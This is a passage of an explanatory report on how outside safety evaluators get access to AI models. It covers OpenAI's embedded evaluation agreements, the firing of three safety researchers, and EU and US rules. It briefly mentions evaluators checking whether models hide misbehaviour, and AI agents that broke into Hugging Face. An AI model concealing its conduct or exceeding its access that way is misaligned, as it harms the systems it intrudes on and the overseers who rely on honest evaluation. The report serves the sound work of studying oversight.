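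The agreements mostly concern whether models hide misbehaviour, not whether safety tuning hides dangerous knowledge. Some of the same access would help researchers study both questions. For example, an evaluator who can question intermediate versions of a model could see when it stopped answering questions about viruses. But OpenAI granted access for particular assessments, so someone who wanted to study suppressed knowledge of biology would have to negotiate access for that.

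Interviews are more restricted than "employee-like" suggests. Apollo Research can talk to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and can suggest others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo has to send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help find what evaluators have overlooked.

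The limits on publication also differ. Apollo Research will publish two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from them, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. The reports can include an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its working conditions as essential.

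Transluce will likewise publish which access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

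OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since employees are not usually limited to speaking with approved colleagues about agreed subjects for a few weeks.

### Why the companies keep limits

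Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI can withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. Companies worry that evaluators who work with several developers will pass secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues agree that this can happen by accident, and add that even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Supervising evaluators also takes time from employees who may have no experience of doing it.

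Boise State Public Radio also quotes OpenAI's reply to its critics. The company said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment for early 2027.

These are reasonable grounds for starting carefully and for keeping a new model design from people who might later advise a competitor, but they don't explain every restriction. An evaluator who has already seen an unreleased model learns no more secrets by publishing a general conclusion about it. Apollo Research argues that outsiders can make a developer's claim more credible by examining sensitive material and reporting only their conclusion. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of the risks with methods from other industries,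 such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which file.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said it had dismissed them for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. According to the Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with the researcher.

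The three researchers called this a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

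In both accounts, contact with an outside safety organisation played a part. They differ on whether anyone disclosed secrets and whether that was the real reason for the firings. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no more specific explanation, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right. Model designs are clearly a sensitive subject across the industry, since Anthropic excluded the same category from its agreement with METR.

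The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR. OpenAI said on X that it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and it announced the new agreement with METR the following month. The effect on other employees may last longer. The three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records exist and which questions to ask, and frightened employees may not speak candidly even if they are on a list of approved interviewees.

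### What the law requires

Because these arrangements are voluntary, a company can usually narrow them or let them expire. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. It is also voluntary, but developers that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. Under the code, access can follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On their reading, a developer could therefore meet the least demanding standard by giving black-box access and minimal information.

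The code is more specific about models already on the market. In the text the European Commission published in July 2025, signatories undertake to give independent evaluators free access to the model version with the fewest safeguards against the risk in question, such as a helpful-only model. Models that qualify as similarly safe to an existing one are exempt, and developers without a helpful-only version don't have to build one. The provision still directly covers access to raw model behaviour, which most other commitments leave to negotiation.

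The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models from August 2026, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. These powers could let the Commission and its experts study how a model behaves without safeguards, but they give university laboratories no right of access.

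American commitments are weaker. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, six technology companies promised to let outsiders check their safety measures. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). An auditor could assess such controls without seeing how the model behaves when they are off. California requires reports on internal use, but these go to the state and don't give outside researchers a model to test.

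### Researchers without an agreement

Most outside researchers have less access than government testers or embedded evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found that most independent assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. Researchers with only this access can measure how often a chatbot refuses, or whether it treats two dialects differently, but they can't find out whether unlearning removed a fact from the model's weights.

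Researchers who test even the public product face legal risks, as NTIA noted, and may also lose their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They also asked companies not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies.

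Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend legal protection for good-faith research and auditing. Researchers would have to follow established good practice to qualify, and careless auditors would still be liable for harm they cause. This would let more people search for faults without fear of punishment. But it would only protect researchers when they use the access they already have, and wouldn't give them a base model, a helpful-only version or permission to fine-tune.

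For access to raw model behaviour, independent researchers mostly turn to open-weight models. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, whereas it tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights, with no company involvement. Much of the evidence on unlearning also comes from open-weight models such as Llama 3, which researchers could retrain and examine without asking permission.

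With an open-weight model, a small university team can study the weights and internal activity, which few evaluators can do with a closed model, though the team usually can't see the training records. It can also publish everything it finds. But results from an open-weight model such as Llama 3, on which anyone can run a relearning test, may not hold for a commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra. Running the same test on GPT-6 Astra requires OpenAI's permission.
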